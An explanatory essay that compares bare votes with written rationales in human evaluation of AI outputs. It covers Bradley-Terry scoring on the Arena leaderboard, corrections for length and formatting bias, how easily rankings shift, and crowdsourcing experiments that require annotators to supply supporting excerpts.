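# Written Rationales and Unexplained Votes in the Human Evaluation of AI Outputs

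## What a vote records and what a written reason adds

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people judge the text, code, speech or images that AI systems produce. Developers use the results to rank systems, find where they go wrong, and train automatic evaluators. The usual task is a pairwise comparison, in which a judge, who may be a crowd worker, a user or an expert, sees two outputs for the same prompt and says which is better.

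Many evaluations record only a verdict, called a bare judgment or vote when it has no explanation. Others also ask for a rationale, the text a judge writes to support the verdict. A verdict with a rationale is an explained judgment. One rationale may contain several reasons, or separate points. Writing takes time that the judge could spend on more comparisons, so anyone running an evaluation on a fixed budget must choose between a few explained judgments and many bare ones.

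### One comparison, four judges

In an invented example, a user asks two AI systems when the Suez Canal opened. Answer A has three tidy paragraphs on the canal's builder, length and importance for trade, but gives the opening year as 1859. Answer B is one sentence that gives the date as November 1869. B is right, and 1859 is the year digging began.

Three judges prefer A and leave no comment. The fourth prefers B and writes: "A gives 1859 as the opening year, but that is when digging started. The canal opened in 1869."

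The judges voted three to one for the wrong answer. A reader of the fourth judge's note can check the date in under a minute, and then has good grounds to overrule the majority, at least if accuracy is what matters. If the fourth judge had been the mistaken one, the same check would have shown that too. Without the note, the reader would know that one judge disagreed but not what to check.

The three votes for A are hard to interpret. The judges may have missed the error, seen it and still found the fuller answer more useful, or clicked on the longer text without reading either answer, and the record would be the same in each case.

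### From votes to scores

Public voting leaderboards collect very large numbers of votes without written reasons. The best-known is Arena, formerly LMArena. By the site's own description, a visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better response. By June 2026 Arena was reporting more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users. The dataset that accompanies *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) holds 6,858 votes on websites that AI models had built for Arena users. Each record contains the user's prompt, the two websites, the logs of how the models built them, and the user's choice, but no written reason for it.

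To get from votes to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Each system has a single strength score s, and the chance that system A beats system B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. To fit the model, a program searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If the four votes on the Suez question were all the data on these two systems, A would have won three times out of four, so exp(s_B − s_A) would have to equal 1/3 and A's score would come out ln 3, or about 1.10, above B's. (Four votes are of course far too few to trust.)

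Real gaps are much smaller. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese digest of Arena's rankings, listed the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 1527 points and the tenth-placed model, Claude Opus 4.7, at 1501. On the usual chess scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, this 26-point gap means the leader beats the tenth-placed model in about 54 of 100 comparisons. When models are this close, operators need thousands of votes to distinguish a real difference between neighbours from chance.

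The formula has no input for reasons, but an operator can still collect them. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaderboard for voice models run by the data company Scale. After voting on two spoken replies, users tick why they disliked the loser (it misheard them, its content was insufficient, or it sounded worse) and may add a comment in their own words. These answers don't affect the ranking, but they helped the team locate faults. Misunderstood speech was the main complaint about GPT Realtime 1.5, at 51%, while complaints about Qwen 3 Omni were almost all about the quality of its speech.

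Arena has run into the Suez problem itself. Checking claims by hand is slow, so, as Arena concedes, votes may not always reflect whether an answer is true. In July 2026 it therefore launched an optional ranking that combines preference with factual accuracy. Software samples comparisons, splits the answers into single claims and uses search agents to check those that can be verified online. This does roughly the fourth judge's work without anybody writing a rationale. Automated checking is thus another alternative to written reasons, besides collecting more votes, though it will not explain why a reader found an answer condescending or badly organised.

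Paid annotation is the other main source of comparisons. A company recruits, trains and pays judges to follow written guidelines, so it can require a rationale, whereas a voting site can only invite one. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators grade each pair on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction and justify the choice in one or two sentences. They then kept the three annotations that agreed most with each other. Applied to the Suez case, that rule would throw out the fourth judge. The rule makes sense where outliers have usually been careless, but it also discards a judge who disagrees because only they did the checking.

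### The forms a rationale takes

The fourth judge could have delivered the same objection in several forms.

| Form | What the fourth judge would hand in |
|---|---|
| Copied excerpt | "opened in 1859", lifted from answer A |
| Free text | "A gives 1859 as the opening year, but that is when digging started. The canal opened in 1869." |
| One comment per criterion | Truthfulness: B, because A has the wrong year. Relevance: tie, both address the question. Overall: B, because the year was the whole question. |
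| Marked errors | "1859" highlighted in A, with the label "wrong date" and the grade "serious" |
| List of separate reasons | (1) A's opening year is wrong. (2) B answers in one sentence. (3) A's background is useful, but the user did not ask for it. |

An excerpt is quick to produce and shows where the judge was looking, but a reader still has to guess what is wrong with it. Marking errors, a method long used to evaluate machine translation, also identifies the kind of fault and often its severity. The tick-boxes in *Voice Showdown* are a coarser version that records the kind of fault but not its location.

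*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest example of written comments on each criterion. Its dataset covers 2,205 pairs of AI responses in seven languages. For every pair, an annotator chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote two or three sentences explaining each choice, for a total of 11,025 explained judgments. Under the guidelines, annotators had to name specific strengths or weaknesses and could not write vague rationales, paste text from the responses or get help from AI tools. The average rationale was about 30 words long.

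One of the published examples is close to the Suez case. The user asked for the title of Chris Tucker's first film. Response A named *House Party 3* (1994), and response B named *Panther* (1995). The annotator wrote five rationales, but the finding appears only in the one for truthfulness, which prefers A, names the correct film, identifies B's error and links to a source. The rationale for overall quality repeats the point about accuracy in more general words. The other three verdicts are ties, and their rationales contain little beyond the statement that both responses are relevant, natural and harmless.

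That ratio seems to be a regular drawback of the format. Ties made up 94.6% of the verdicts on safety, 72.4% of those on truthfulness and more than half of those across all five criteria, and each tie had its own explanation. But in 225 comparisons, about a tenth of the total, annotators favoured one response on one criterion and the other response on another. A single vote would not have recorded those trade-offs. The 2026 version of the data also has one option for both "both are good" and "both are bad", so only the rationale can show which the annotator meant. An earlier English-only version, described in *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), had a separate option for each.

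Two features of *PRIMEAPE* limit what it can show about people. A single annotator labelled each pair before a review, so *PRIMEAPE* does not measure how often independent judges would have agreed on verdicts or reasons. Annotators also rejected any item that required special expertise or more than 15 minutes of fact-checking, which probably removed many of the errors a casual voter would be most likely to miss.

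A list of separate reasons can begin as free text. Mikhailov and colleagues point to HelpSteer3-Atomic, a set of 1,000 pairs in which a model has broken human justifications into individual criticisms. Comparing two such lists point by point shows whether judges who agree on the verdict had the same reasons for it.

### The effect of asking and the effect of reading

A rationale can improve an evaluation in two ways. One is that having to write it can change the judge's vote. Suppose that the fourth judge leaned towards A like the others, but the form required a reason. While looking for one, she noticed the wrong date and voted for B instead. The operator could now delete her note without losing any of the benefit, because her vote already reflects what she found. Asking for a reason has raised judgment accuracy (*a*), the chance that a recorded verdict matches the reference answer or, where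 there is none, the judge's considered view. Asking could also lower *a* if judges settle for whichever answer is easier to defend in two sentences.

Suppose instead that she knew the date all along and would have voted for B anyway. Asking her for a reason doesn't change her verdict, so *a* stays the same. But whoever pools the four verdicts now has a fact to check, and may choose B even though the vote was three to one against it. This benefit depends on the operator reading her reason.

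An experimenter can measure how writing a rationale affects judges' verdicts by randomly assigning judges to vote with or without writing one, then comparing the verdicts with the rationales hidden. To measure how reading a rationale affects readers, the experimenter can take a fixed set of explained judgments and show some readers the verdicts alone and others the verdicts with the rationales. A study that compares bare votes with verdicts accompanied by rationales measures the two effects combined and cannot separate them.

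Optional comments also make it harder to tell what a written reason adds, because people who choose to write one may differ from people who don't. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans*, Popp, Keck and colleagues gave participants an open text field on every page, but participants used it irregularly, and often only after a supervisor reminded them. If votes with comments on a leaderboard turned out to be more accurate than votes without them, the reason might just be that careful people are more likely to comment.

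Every annotator in *PRIMEAPE* had to write a rationale, so the human data contain no verdicts without one for comparison. Mikhailov and colleagues did test twelve AI models as judges with and without rationales. They scored agreement with the human verdicts by macro-F1, which gives A, B and tie equal weight. Asking for rationales raised the average score by 1.4 points when a model judged all five criteria at once, but lowered it by 1.5 when the model judged each criterion separately. The 1.4-point gain may not reflect better judgment, because the three weakest models improved by 7 points on average while also returning far more usable verdicts, and six of the other nine got worse. These results don't transfer directly to people, but they show how an apparent effect of asking for rationales can come from better-formatted answers.

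In the same study, human readers saw rationales that automatic judges had written for wrong verdicts, meaning verdicts that disagreed with the human reference. Without seeing the prompt or the responses, readers could recover the judge's verdict from 87% of these rationales and the correct one from only 2%, so a rationale can fit its verdict well even when the verdict is wrong. From the human rationales, readers recovered the annotator's verdict 99% of the time. This suggests that the rationales were clear, but readers could recover the verdict just as easily from a note reading "B is better". Such a note is an example of label leakage, because it reveals the verdict by restating it without giving grounds. The Suez note is useful because it contains a date that a stranger can look up.

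### "Worth more" for what, and at what price

An explained judgment contains everything a bare one does, plus some text, so if nothing else changed, it could hardly be worth less. But if it costs *k* times as much, it is worth collecting only if it serves the evaluator's purpose better than *k* bare judgments would.

Good figures for *k* are scarce. In *PRIMEAPE* a pair took 12 minutes on average at $25 an hour, so about $5 bought five explained judgments. Popp and colleagues timed pairwise comparison without compulsory comments. Their participants took 61 minutes to compare 28 pairs drawn from eight short texts on ten criteria, or a little over two minutes a pair. The tasks differ too much for the ratio of these times to estimate *k*, but it suggests that writing and fact-checking add more than a little time. Pairwise comparison may itself be expensive. Participants who rated the same eight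 texts one at a time on a five-point scale finished in 26 minutes, and the study put the cost of comparing four models at about €169 by ratings and €3,673 by pairs. The sample sizes behind those two sums are unreliable because the study had only five participants per method.

The choice between votes and written reasons depends at least as much on the purpose as on the price. Someone who wants to rank two systems across thousands of everyday questions gains little from one note about the Suez Canal and would probably do better to buy votes on fresh prompts, unless the voters share a bias toward polished writing, which more votes would only repeat. Someone who wants to find faults needs the note, because it points out the problem with the date, which no number of unexplained votes for A would reveal. It is less clear which is more useful for training an automatic judge. The three votes reward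 everything that distinguishes A from B, including length and tidy paragraphs. The note singles out the year, but its value depends on whether the training method can use the text.

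## How much a larger number of votes can settle

### The case for asking only for a verdict

Voting takes a second or two once a judge has read the two answers, and a public site doesn't pay its voters. The voters also supply the prompts, so the questions are ones somebody wanted answered. Arena's (2026) text leaderboard of 22 November covers 427 models and draws on 9,241,799 votes, more than 800 times the number of explained judgments in *PRIMEAPE*.

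Research on school assessment offers another argument for collecting verdicts without reasons. In comparative judgement, teachers say which of two pieces of student work is better, and a statistical model turns their verdicts into a scale. *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) recounts Pollitt's 2012 argument that this task is simple enough to give reliable results without specifying criteria or calibrating the markers. Two teachers who agree that one essay is better may still disagree about how many marks it deserves for organisation, or one may mark more harshly than the other. A direct comparison avoids both problems. If the same holds for AI outputs, asking judges for a reason under every criterion adds work and gives them more to disagree about.

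"Reliable" here means that a second panel of teachers would produce much the same order, though that order could still be wrong. Teachers also bring shared training to the task, whereas a visitor to a voting site may know nothing about the Suez Canal. Nam and colleagues asked experienced teachers which of three comments on a student's work was the odd one out, and guided their judgments by telling them what to compare, such as the change to the essay that each comment recommended.

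### Inferring reasons from votes

A large set of votes can reveal some of the voters' reasons. If answers with bullet points keep beating answers without them, an analyst can infer that voters prefer bullet points, even though no voter wrote that down.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had language models draw such inferences in words. From each pair and its vote, a model proposed principles that might explain the vote, such as a preference for politeness. Software grouped near-duplicates and kept one from each group. The model then applied every remaining principle to the pairs, and the principles that best matched the real votes went into a short list, called a constitution. Findeis and colleagues tested the constitution by having a model use it to predict votes.

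In the hardest test on human data, Findeis and colleagues reversed every vote so that the model could not succeed by relying on its built-in preferences. A constitution drawn from 65 reversed votes raised GPT-4o's agreement with 65 unseen ones from 27% to 66%. The principles clearly captured some of the pattern in the votes, but the model still disagreed with about a third of them. Findeis and colleagues also warn that different constitutions may reproduce the same votes. A principle in a constitution therefore need not be one that any voter applied.

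In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turned each answer into a numerical vector, took the difference between the two vectors in each pair, and trained a small network to express that difference through a few recurring features. This produced 32 features for each dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model named each feature from examples, another checked the name on 300 other pairs, and a regression estimated how strongly the feature was associated with winning, holding length constant. In Arena's votes, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, and refusing the user's request was associated with a win rate 31 points lower.

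Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance. Movva and colleagues also checked the features against the reasons that some judges in one dataset had written down. At least one active feature matched the written explanation in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The method therefore recovers some of what people say, but much of the raw match rate would arise by chance.

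Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness may dominate those votes and the vectors probably do not capture it. This excludes the Suez case. The deciding fact there concerns only one pair of answers, so the network has no pattern to detect across many votes.

### How many votes a small difference needs

Suppose that system A deserves to win 52% of its comparisons with system B, which corresponds to a lead of about 14 points on Arena's scale. In *n* votes, A's observed share has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, and 95% of the time chance keeps it within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. To tell 52% from an even match, the operator needs that margin to be no larger than the two-point gap:

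1.96 × 0.5 / √n = 0.02, so n = (0.98 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,400

The bare minimum is 2,400 votes. With that many, the operator would detect a true share of 52% only about half the time, because the observed share falls below 52% as often as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the operator needs about 4,900 votes. Halving the gap between the true share and 50% quadruples both vote counts.

The calculation also assumes that every verdict is correct. Suppose instead that each is correct with probability *a*, and that errors are equally likely whichever answer deserved to win. A's expected share becomes

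a × 0.52 + (1 − a) × 0.48 = 0.50 + (2a − 1) × 0.02

As long as *a* is above one half, random errors leave A in front but shrink its lead to (2a − 1) times its original size. The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so it grows by a factor of 1/(2a − 1)².

| Judgment accuracy (a) | A's expected share | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.0% | 2,400 |
| 0.90 | 51.6% | 3,750 |
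| 0.80 | 51.2% | 6,700 |
| 0.65 | 50.6% | 26,700 |
| 0.55 | 50.2% | 240,000 |

One vote at an accuracy of 0.80 is therefore worth four at 0.65, and both levels occur in the experiments covered in the next section. If asking for a reason raised accuracy by that much, an explained judgment would be worth buying at anything less than four times the price of a vote, even if the operator discarded the text. Smaller gains in accuracy help much less. Going from 0.65 to 0.70 makes a judgment worth about 1.8 of the old ones, and going from 0.90 to 0.95 makes it worth only about 1.3. Asking for reasons in order to improve verdicts therefore makes the most sense where the verdicts are poor to begin with.

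On Arena's November leaderboard, first and second place were seven points apart, so the first-place model would be expected to get about 51% of the votes between them. Separating the two by direct comparison would take about 9,500 votes. This figure needs no further adjustment for errors, since the scores come from the votes as people cast them. But the 427 models form about 91,000 possible pairs, with roughly 100 votes per pair, so the ranking has to rely on indirect comparisons through shared opponents.

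*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the amount of data needed depends on how well the comparisons connect the items as well as on the size of the gaps. It also covers preferences that no single score per item can fit, such as when voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. With unlimited votes, the Bradley-Terry model then converges to the closest fit its formula allows, and the pairs that people compare most often influence that fit the most.

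### Errors that judges share

Extra votes cancel out errors that go in both directions. They do nothing about an error that most judges make in the same direction.

Suppose now that B deserves to win 52% of the time, but A writes longer answers and a common taste for length moves four points of the vote to A. B's expected share is 48%. In a poll of 100 votes, B still comes out ahead about a third of the time. With 2,400 votes it does so about once in forty polls, and with 10,000 about once in 30,000. The operator has paid for 9,900 more votes and is now almost certain of the wrong answer. (Judges who merely rely on the same information also add less than their number suggests, as a later section explains.)

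If an operator can measure the thing that judges are overvaluing, statistics can remove part of the effect. In 2024 the research group then running the site added four features to the Bradley-Terry formula, as LMSYS (2024) explains: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length alone, the corrected formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s_A − s_B + β(length_A − length_B)]))

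The program estimates β together with the scores. It can separate the two because the same model writes long answers to some prompts and short ones to others. If longer answers win more often whichever model wrote them, β comes out positive, and the scores no longer include that advantage. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without this correction.

The method can correct only for features that someone has chosen to measure, so a confident tone or flattery still affects a model's score unless it happens to vary with length or formatting. The method can also overcorrect, because some long answers win by explaining more, and β doesn't separate the effect of extra explanation from that of padding. β is also an average, so it doesn't reflect that a list may help in a recipe but be out of place in a letter of condolence.

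Someone also has to decide which patterns in the votes count as biases. Arena's voters disliked refusals even more strongly than they liked formatting. A developer of a general assistant may regard that as a fair complaint about unhelpful models, while a safety team will notice that the refused requests were often for toxic content. Movva and colleagues, whose method found the pattern, judged it to be a fault. They relabelled the votes in question and improved a model's safety score by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

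New sources of votes can bring new biases. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models, and in May it began counting the resulting votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the additional votes narrowed the margins of error, but they also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to. Arena added corrections for both biases, which was easy once they were found because the site records where each answer appeared and which company made each model. It does not record whether a voter checked a date, so it cannot correct for unchecked facts in the same way.

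### How easily the top of a leaderboard moves

The site began as a doctoral research project at UC Berkeley and took the name Arena in January 2026, so most studies call it Chatbot Arena or LMArena.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, investigated how few votes one would have to delete to change the leader. Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, they estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones, and recalculated the scores exactly. The reported changes of leader are therefore real, although the search may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader.

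| Dataset | Who judged | Deletions that change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
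| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The test mostly shows that the two leading models were almost tied. It deliberately removes the votes that most affect the ranking, so it doesn't show that the ranking would change if two random visitors hadn't voted. Rankings based on basketball results are also easy to change in this way, and people don't take that as evidence that the games were scored carelessly.

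The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is likely due to its expert judges and carefully designed questions. The experts probably explain only part of the difference, because the ranking was also fairly robust when an AI model did the judging. MT-bench also compares only six models, and wider gaps between them would make the ranking more robust too.

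In the two votes that decided the Chatbot Arena ranking, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to the models in 43rd and 45th place. Without those losses, it would have overtaken GPT-4-0125-preview. The voters may have clicked the wrong button or noticed a mistake in GPT-4's answer. Huang and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.1, to assess both votes, and it rated them atypical, but a sentence from each voter explaining the choice would have been better evidence. Among other improvements, Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are.

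Careless voting is a more ordinary problem. Huang and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced 10% of votes with random ones and found that two models moved by up to five places. If the random votes fall evenly across all models, they shrink every lead by a tenth. The operator can make up for that with about 23% more votes. A five-place move under those conditions would again suggest that the models were close together in score.

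Hostile votes all push in one direction, so they act more like a shared bias than random error. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes an attacker who works out which model wrote an answer, with more than 95% accuracy, and then always votes for or against that model. In an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, roughly a thousand such votes could alter the ranking. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defences beyond the existing bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users.

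The site also filters ordinary votes. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a cap on votes for the most frequently repeated prompts removes about 10% of all votes, and a filter for conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity affects less than 4%. Under Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only if the models were anonymous at the time, but one person may vote as often as they like. A vote from a visitor who clicked on the longer Suez answer without reading either would pass all these checks.

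*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique published in 2025, focused more on the developers of the models. According to the AI company Cohere's summary, its researchers analysed two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers and found that private testing gave some providers an unfair advantage. A developer could enter many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the one that scored best.

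Picking the highest-scoring of many versions can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. After 3,000 votes a score has a standard error of about six points, and the highest of 50 identical versions' scores will on average be a little over two standard errors too high, or about 14 points. LMArena, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, gave a similar figure of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It objected that the critics' estimate of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores, and added that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive after release.

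LMArena called the effect minimal, but on the November 2026 leaderboard only 11 points separate third place from tenth. The critics had also entered the same model twice, and it scored 1069 and 1054. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap. By the same reasoning, a 15-point gap between two different models with similarly wide margins is no evidence that one is better.

The operators have since changed some of the rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the current policy, openly allows developers to test several versions, but it labels the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking. At that minimum, the 95% margin of error is still around 20 points in either direction, nearly as large as the gap between first and tenth place.

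New votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the developer picked the version that best suits the tastes of Arena's voters, since the new voters have the same tastes. LMArena counts such a version as a real improvement because people do prefer it, while critics consider it fitted to the leaderboard. Deciding between these views would require knowing why people preferred that version.

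## Whether asking for a reason improves the judgment

The accuracies of 0.65 and 0.80 used in the last section come from *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016), an experiment in which paid crowd workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search query. Some workers gave only a verdict, while others also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. The researchers scored both sets of verdicts without using the copied text, so the comparison measures the effect of asking for a reason, separately from any benefit of reading it.

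### Search results judged with and without an excerpt

The experiment ran on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a query, a short account of what the searcher wanted and a web page, and picked one of four grades from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". Five workers judged each of 700 pages in each design, giving 3,500 judgments with an excerpt and 3,500 without. Workers earned five cents a judgment in both designs. Anyone could take part, and the researchers used no test questions to exclude careless workers.

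The reference answers came from assessors at TREC, a long-running evaluation of search engines organised by the US standards institute NIST. The main results reduce all grades to "relevant" or "not relevant".

| What the worker supplied | Accuracy of one judgment | Accuracy of five, pooled | Agreement between workers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65% | 86% | 0.61 |
| Verdict and excerpt | 80% | 92% | 0.79 |

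(Kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.)

Of the 700 pages, 54% were relevant, so a worker who answered "relevant" every time without opening a page would have scored 54%. The workers who gave only verdicts scored just 11 points higher. Many of them probably hadn't read the pages carefully, and having to find a passage may have made them do so. McDonnell and colleagues also suspected that requiring an excerpt discourages cheating, because finding a plausible one for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the job honestly.

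Another possibility is that careless workers avoided the excerpt design. Workers on such a marketplace can decline or abandon a job, and Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) concede in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, a reanalysis by the same team, that equal pay may have put some people off the job that looked longer. They could at least check whether the excerpt design had attracted more experienced workers. In the 43% of the data that remained after a later loss, workers who had completed 20 or more tasks supplied about three quarters of the judgments in each design. Among less experienced workers, accuracy was about 13 points higher with excerpts, and among experienced workers it was about 15 points higher.

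Experience isn't the same as diligence, so this doesn't rule out selection. A company that pays for judgments may not care whether the requirement makes careless workers more careful or drives them away, since it gets better verdicts either way. The requirement is riskier for a voting site, because it could drive away careful visitors too.

Asking for an excerpt added surprisingly little time. In a pilot study, the team paid ten cents for a judgment with an excerpt and five cents for one without, but experienced workers came to need about the same time for both. In the main experiment, these workers averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. If pay is proportional to time, a judgment with an excerpt cost only about 7% more than one without, or *k* ≈ 1.07 in the notation used earlier.

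That figure applies to experienced workers. Everyone was much slower at the start, and workers who had to find an excerpt sped up more gradually. Only 8% of workers completed 20 or more tasks, although they supplied about half of all the judgments. An operator whose judges visit once and vote on only a few pairs should expect a higher *k*.

### The exchange rate on these data

By the last section's formula, one judgment at an accuracy of 0.80 is worth four at 0.65. The pooled results make it possible to test the assumption behind such figures, that judges make their errors independently. If each of five judges is right with probability *a*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

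a⁵ + 5a⁴(1 − a) + 10a³(1 − a)²

For *a* = 0.65 this comes to 0.116 + 0.312 + 0.336, or 76%. For three judges the formula is a³ + 3a²(1 − a), which gives 90% for *a* = 0.80.

| Judgments pooled | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare | 76% | 84% to 86% |
| Three explained | 90% | just under 90% |
| Five explained | 94% | 92% |

The prediction for explained judgments is close, but the one for bare judgments is far too low. Part of the gap comes from how the judgments were pooled. Kutlu and colleagues report that a simple majority of the bare judgments reached 84%. The 86% comes from Dawid and Skene's statistical method, which estimates each worker's reliability and weights the votes accordingly. This method did not improve the result for explained judgments, which Kutlu and colleagues take as a sign that the excerpt requirement had already kept out some of the poor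 work.

Even 84% is too high for independent votes with an average accuracy of 65%. If some pages are easier than others, the most favourable mix would still bring a simple majority to only about 78%. A more likely explanation is that the researchers pooled the votes on the four-grade scale and reduced the result to two grades afterwards. Suppose three workers wrongly judge a relevant page, two choosing "Probably Not Relevant" and one "Definitely Not Relevant", while two others choose "Definitely Relevant". The right answer then ties for first place instead of losing three to two. If right answers always fell on one grade and wrong ones split evenly between two, this alone would raise the predicted accuracy from 76% to 83%.

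Whatever the reason, five bare votes together gave a more accurate verdict on a page than their individual accuracy would suggest. They performed like five independent votes with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.72 each. Five explained judgments performed like five independent ones with an accuracy of about 0.78 each. With these values, the last section's formula makes an explained judgment worth a little under two bare votes.

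The two-to-one ratio may be slightly too low, because the explained judgments had little room to improve. TREC's assessors had judged copies of the pages from 2009, while the crowd saw the live versions. One of the researchers judged 200 of the live pages without seeing the reference answers and matched them on 95%, so the explained judgments' 92% is close to the best that could be expected.

The four-to-one figure therefore falls to about two to one when someone collects several judgments on the same item to settle it. Four to one is still the better figure when someone collects one vote on each of thousands of prompts and adds them up, because the accuracy of each vote then determines how much of a system's lead remains in the total. At either ratio, excerpts would be well worth the extra 7% of time they take.

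### A second worker who reads the excerpt

McDonnell and colleagues also tried a two-stage design. One worker graded a page and copied an excerpt from it. Four others then saw the page with the first worker's grade and excerpt, and each either confirmed the grade or changed it and wrote a sentence or two saying why.

Tom was wrong about 22% of the pages. The reviewers corrected 82% of these errors (18 of the 22 percentage points) and didn't overturn any of his correct verdicts. In one corrected case, Alice wanted to adopt a dog, and Tom had graded a page "Definitely Not Relevant" while quoting a passage about dogs that needed new homes. This looks like a misclick, which a vote without a rationale would not have revealed.

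Correcting 18 of 22 percentage points brings accuracy to 96%, the study's figure for Tom and four reviewers pooled. With a single reviewer, accuracy was 85%, so the 82% correction rate probably describes the panel rather than one person. A reviewer's own accuracy may have been higher than 85%, because the researchers counted any page on which Tom and the reviewer disagreed as not relevant. Still, two judgments in sequence did about as well as five judgments without reasons, at two fifths of the cost. Reviewing took 26 seconds on average.

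It isn't clear how much of this came from the excerpt, because no group of reviewers saw Tom's grade without it. The reviewers also had to explain their own verdicts, which may have improved those verdicts just as asking Tom for an excerpt improved his.

### The method on a harder set of pages

Two years later, the team used excerpts on a much larger scale in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), collecting 24,955 judgments of 4,991 pages from a newer TREC collection. Every worker had to supply an excerpt, so the study can't show what effect asking for one had, but it does show how much accuracy depends on other things. Five pooled judgments matched TREC's verdict on 80% of the pages, down from 92% in the earlier study.

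The pages, the topics and the way of sampling them had all changed. The newer topics also had only a one-sentence description, which left more to interpretation. For the question of which folk remedies soothe a sore throat, most of the crowd counted home and herbal remedies, but TREC's assessor apparently didn't, which workers could not have learned however carefully they read.

Misunderstandings of this kind also weaken pooling, because they affect most of the judges at once. The published spread of votes implies that a single judgment in the 2018 data was right about 73% of the time. Pooling five independent judgments should then have raised accuracy to 88%, but the explained votes reached only 80%. In the 2016 experiment, votes without explanations had pooled better than the independence formula predicts. An operator would do better to measure pooled accuracy on a sample of items than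 to calculate it from the accuracy of single judgments.

Changing the order of the work affected accuracy about as much as asking for reasons did. On 370 of the pages, Kutlu and colleagues compared workers who judged page after page on one topic with workers who switched between topics. Pooled accuracy was 78.1% in the first group and 67.3% in the second, though both groups supplied excerpts. Judges who stay on one topic can settle on how much information is enough. Anyone who compares AI outputs could try this at almost no cost by giving each judge a run of similar prompts.

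Some of the crowd's apparent errors were errors in TREC's own judgments. Two of the researchers re-judged 200 pages on which the crowd and TREC disagreed, and they disagreed with TREC on 48.5% of them. If their findings held for all the disagreements, the crowd's accuracy would be closer to 90% than 80%. The workers' excerpts helped the researchers understand the crowd's decisions, but TREC's assessors had left no reasons, so their odd judgments remained unexplained. The team had the same problem in its first pilot study, where the crowd and one of the researchers agreed with each other but not with the reference answers, and nobody could find out why.

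Excerpts didn't guarantee honest work either. In the 2018 data, 11.5% of the judgments came with text from some other document.

### When the reason costs more

In other studies, asking for reasons took more time and helped less. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) introduced the idea of having annotators highlight the evidence for a label, so that a program could learn to classify texts from fewer examples. The annotators read film reviews, decided whether each was positive or negative, and marked the words and phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. Marking the evidence doubled the time they needed, although the researchers had expected it to take little extra effort because the annotators were already reading the reviews.

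Kutlu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between this result and their own figure of two seconds. The film annotators had to mark several passages per review, and picking out single suggestive words may be less natural than copying a sentence. The annotators, one of the researchers and two students, probably also took the job more seriously than anonymous workers paid by the piece.

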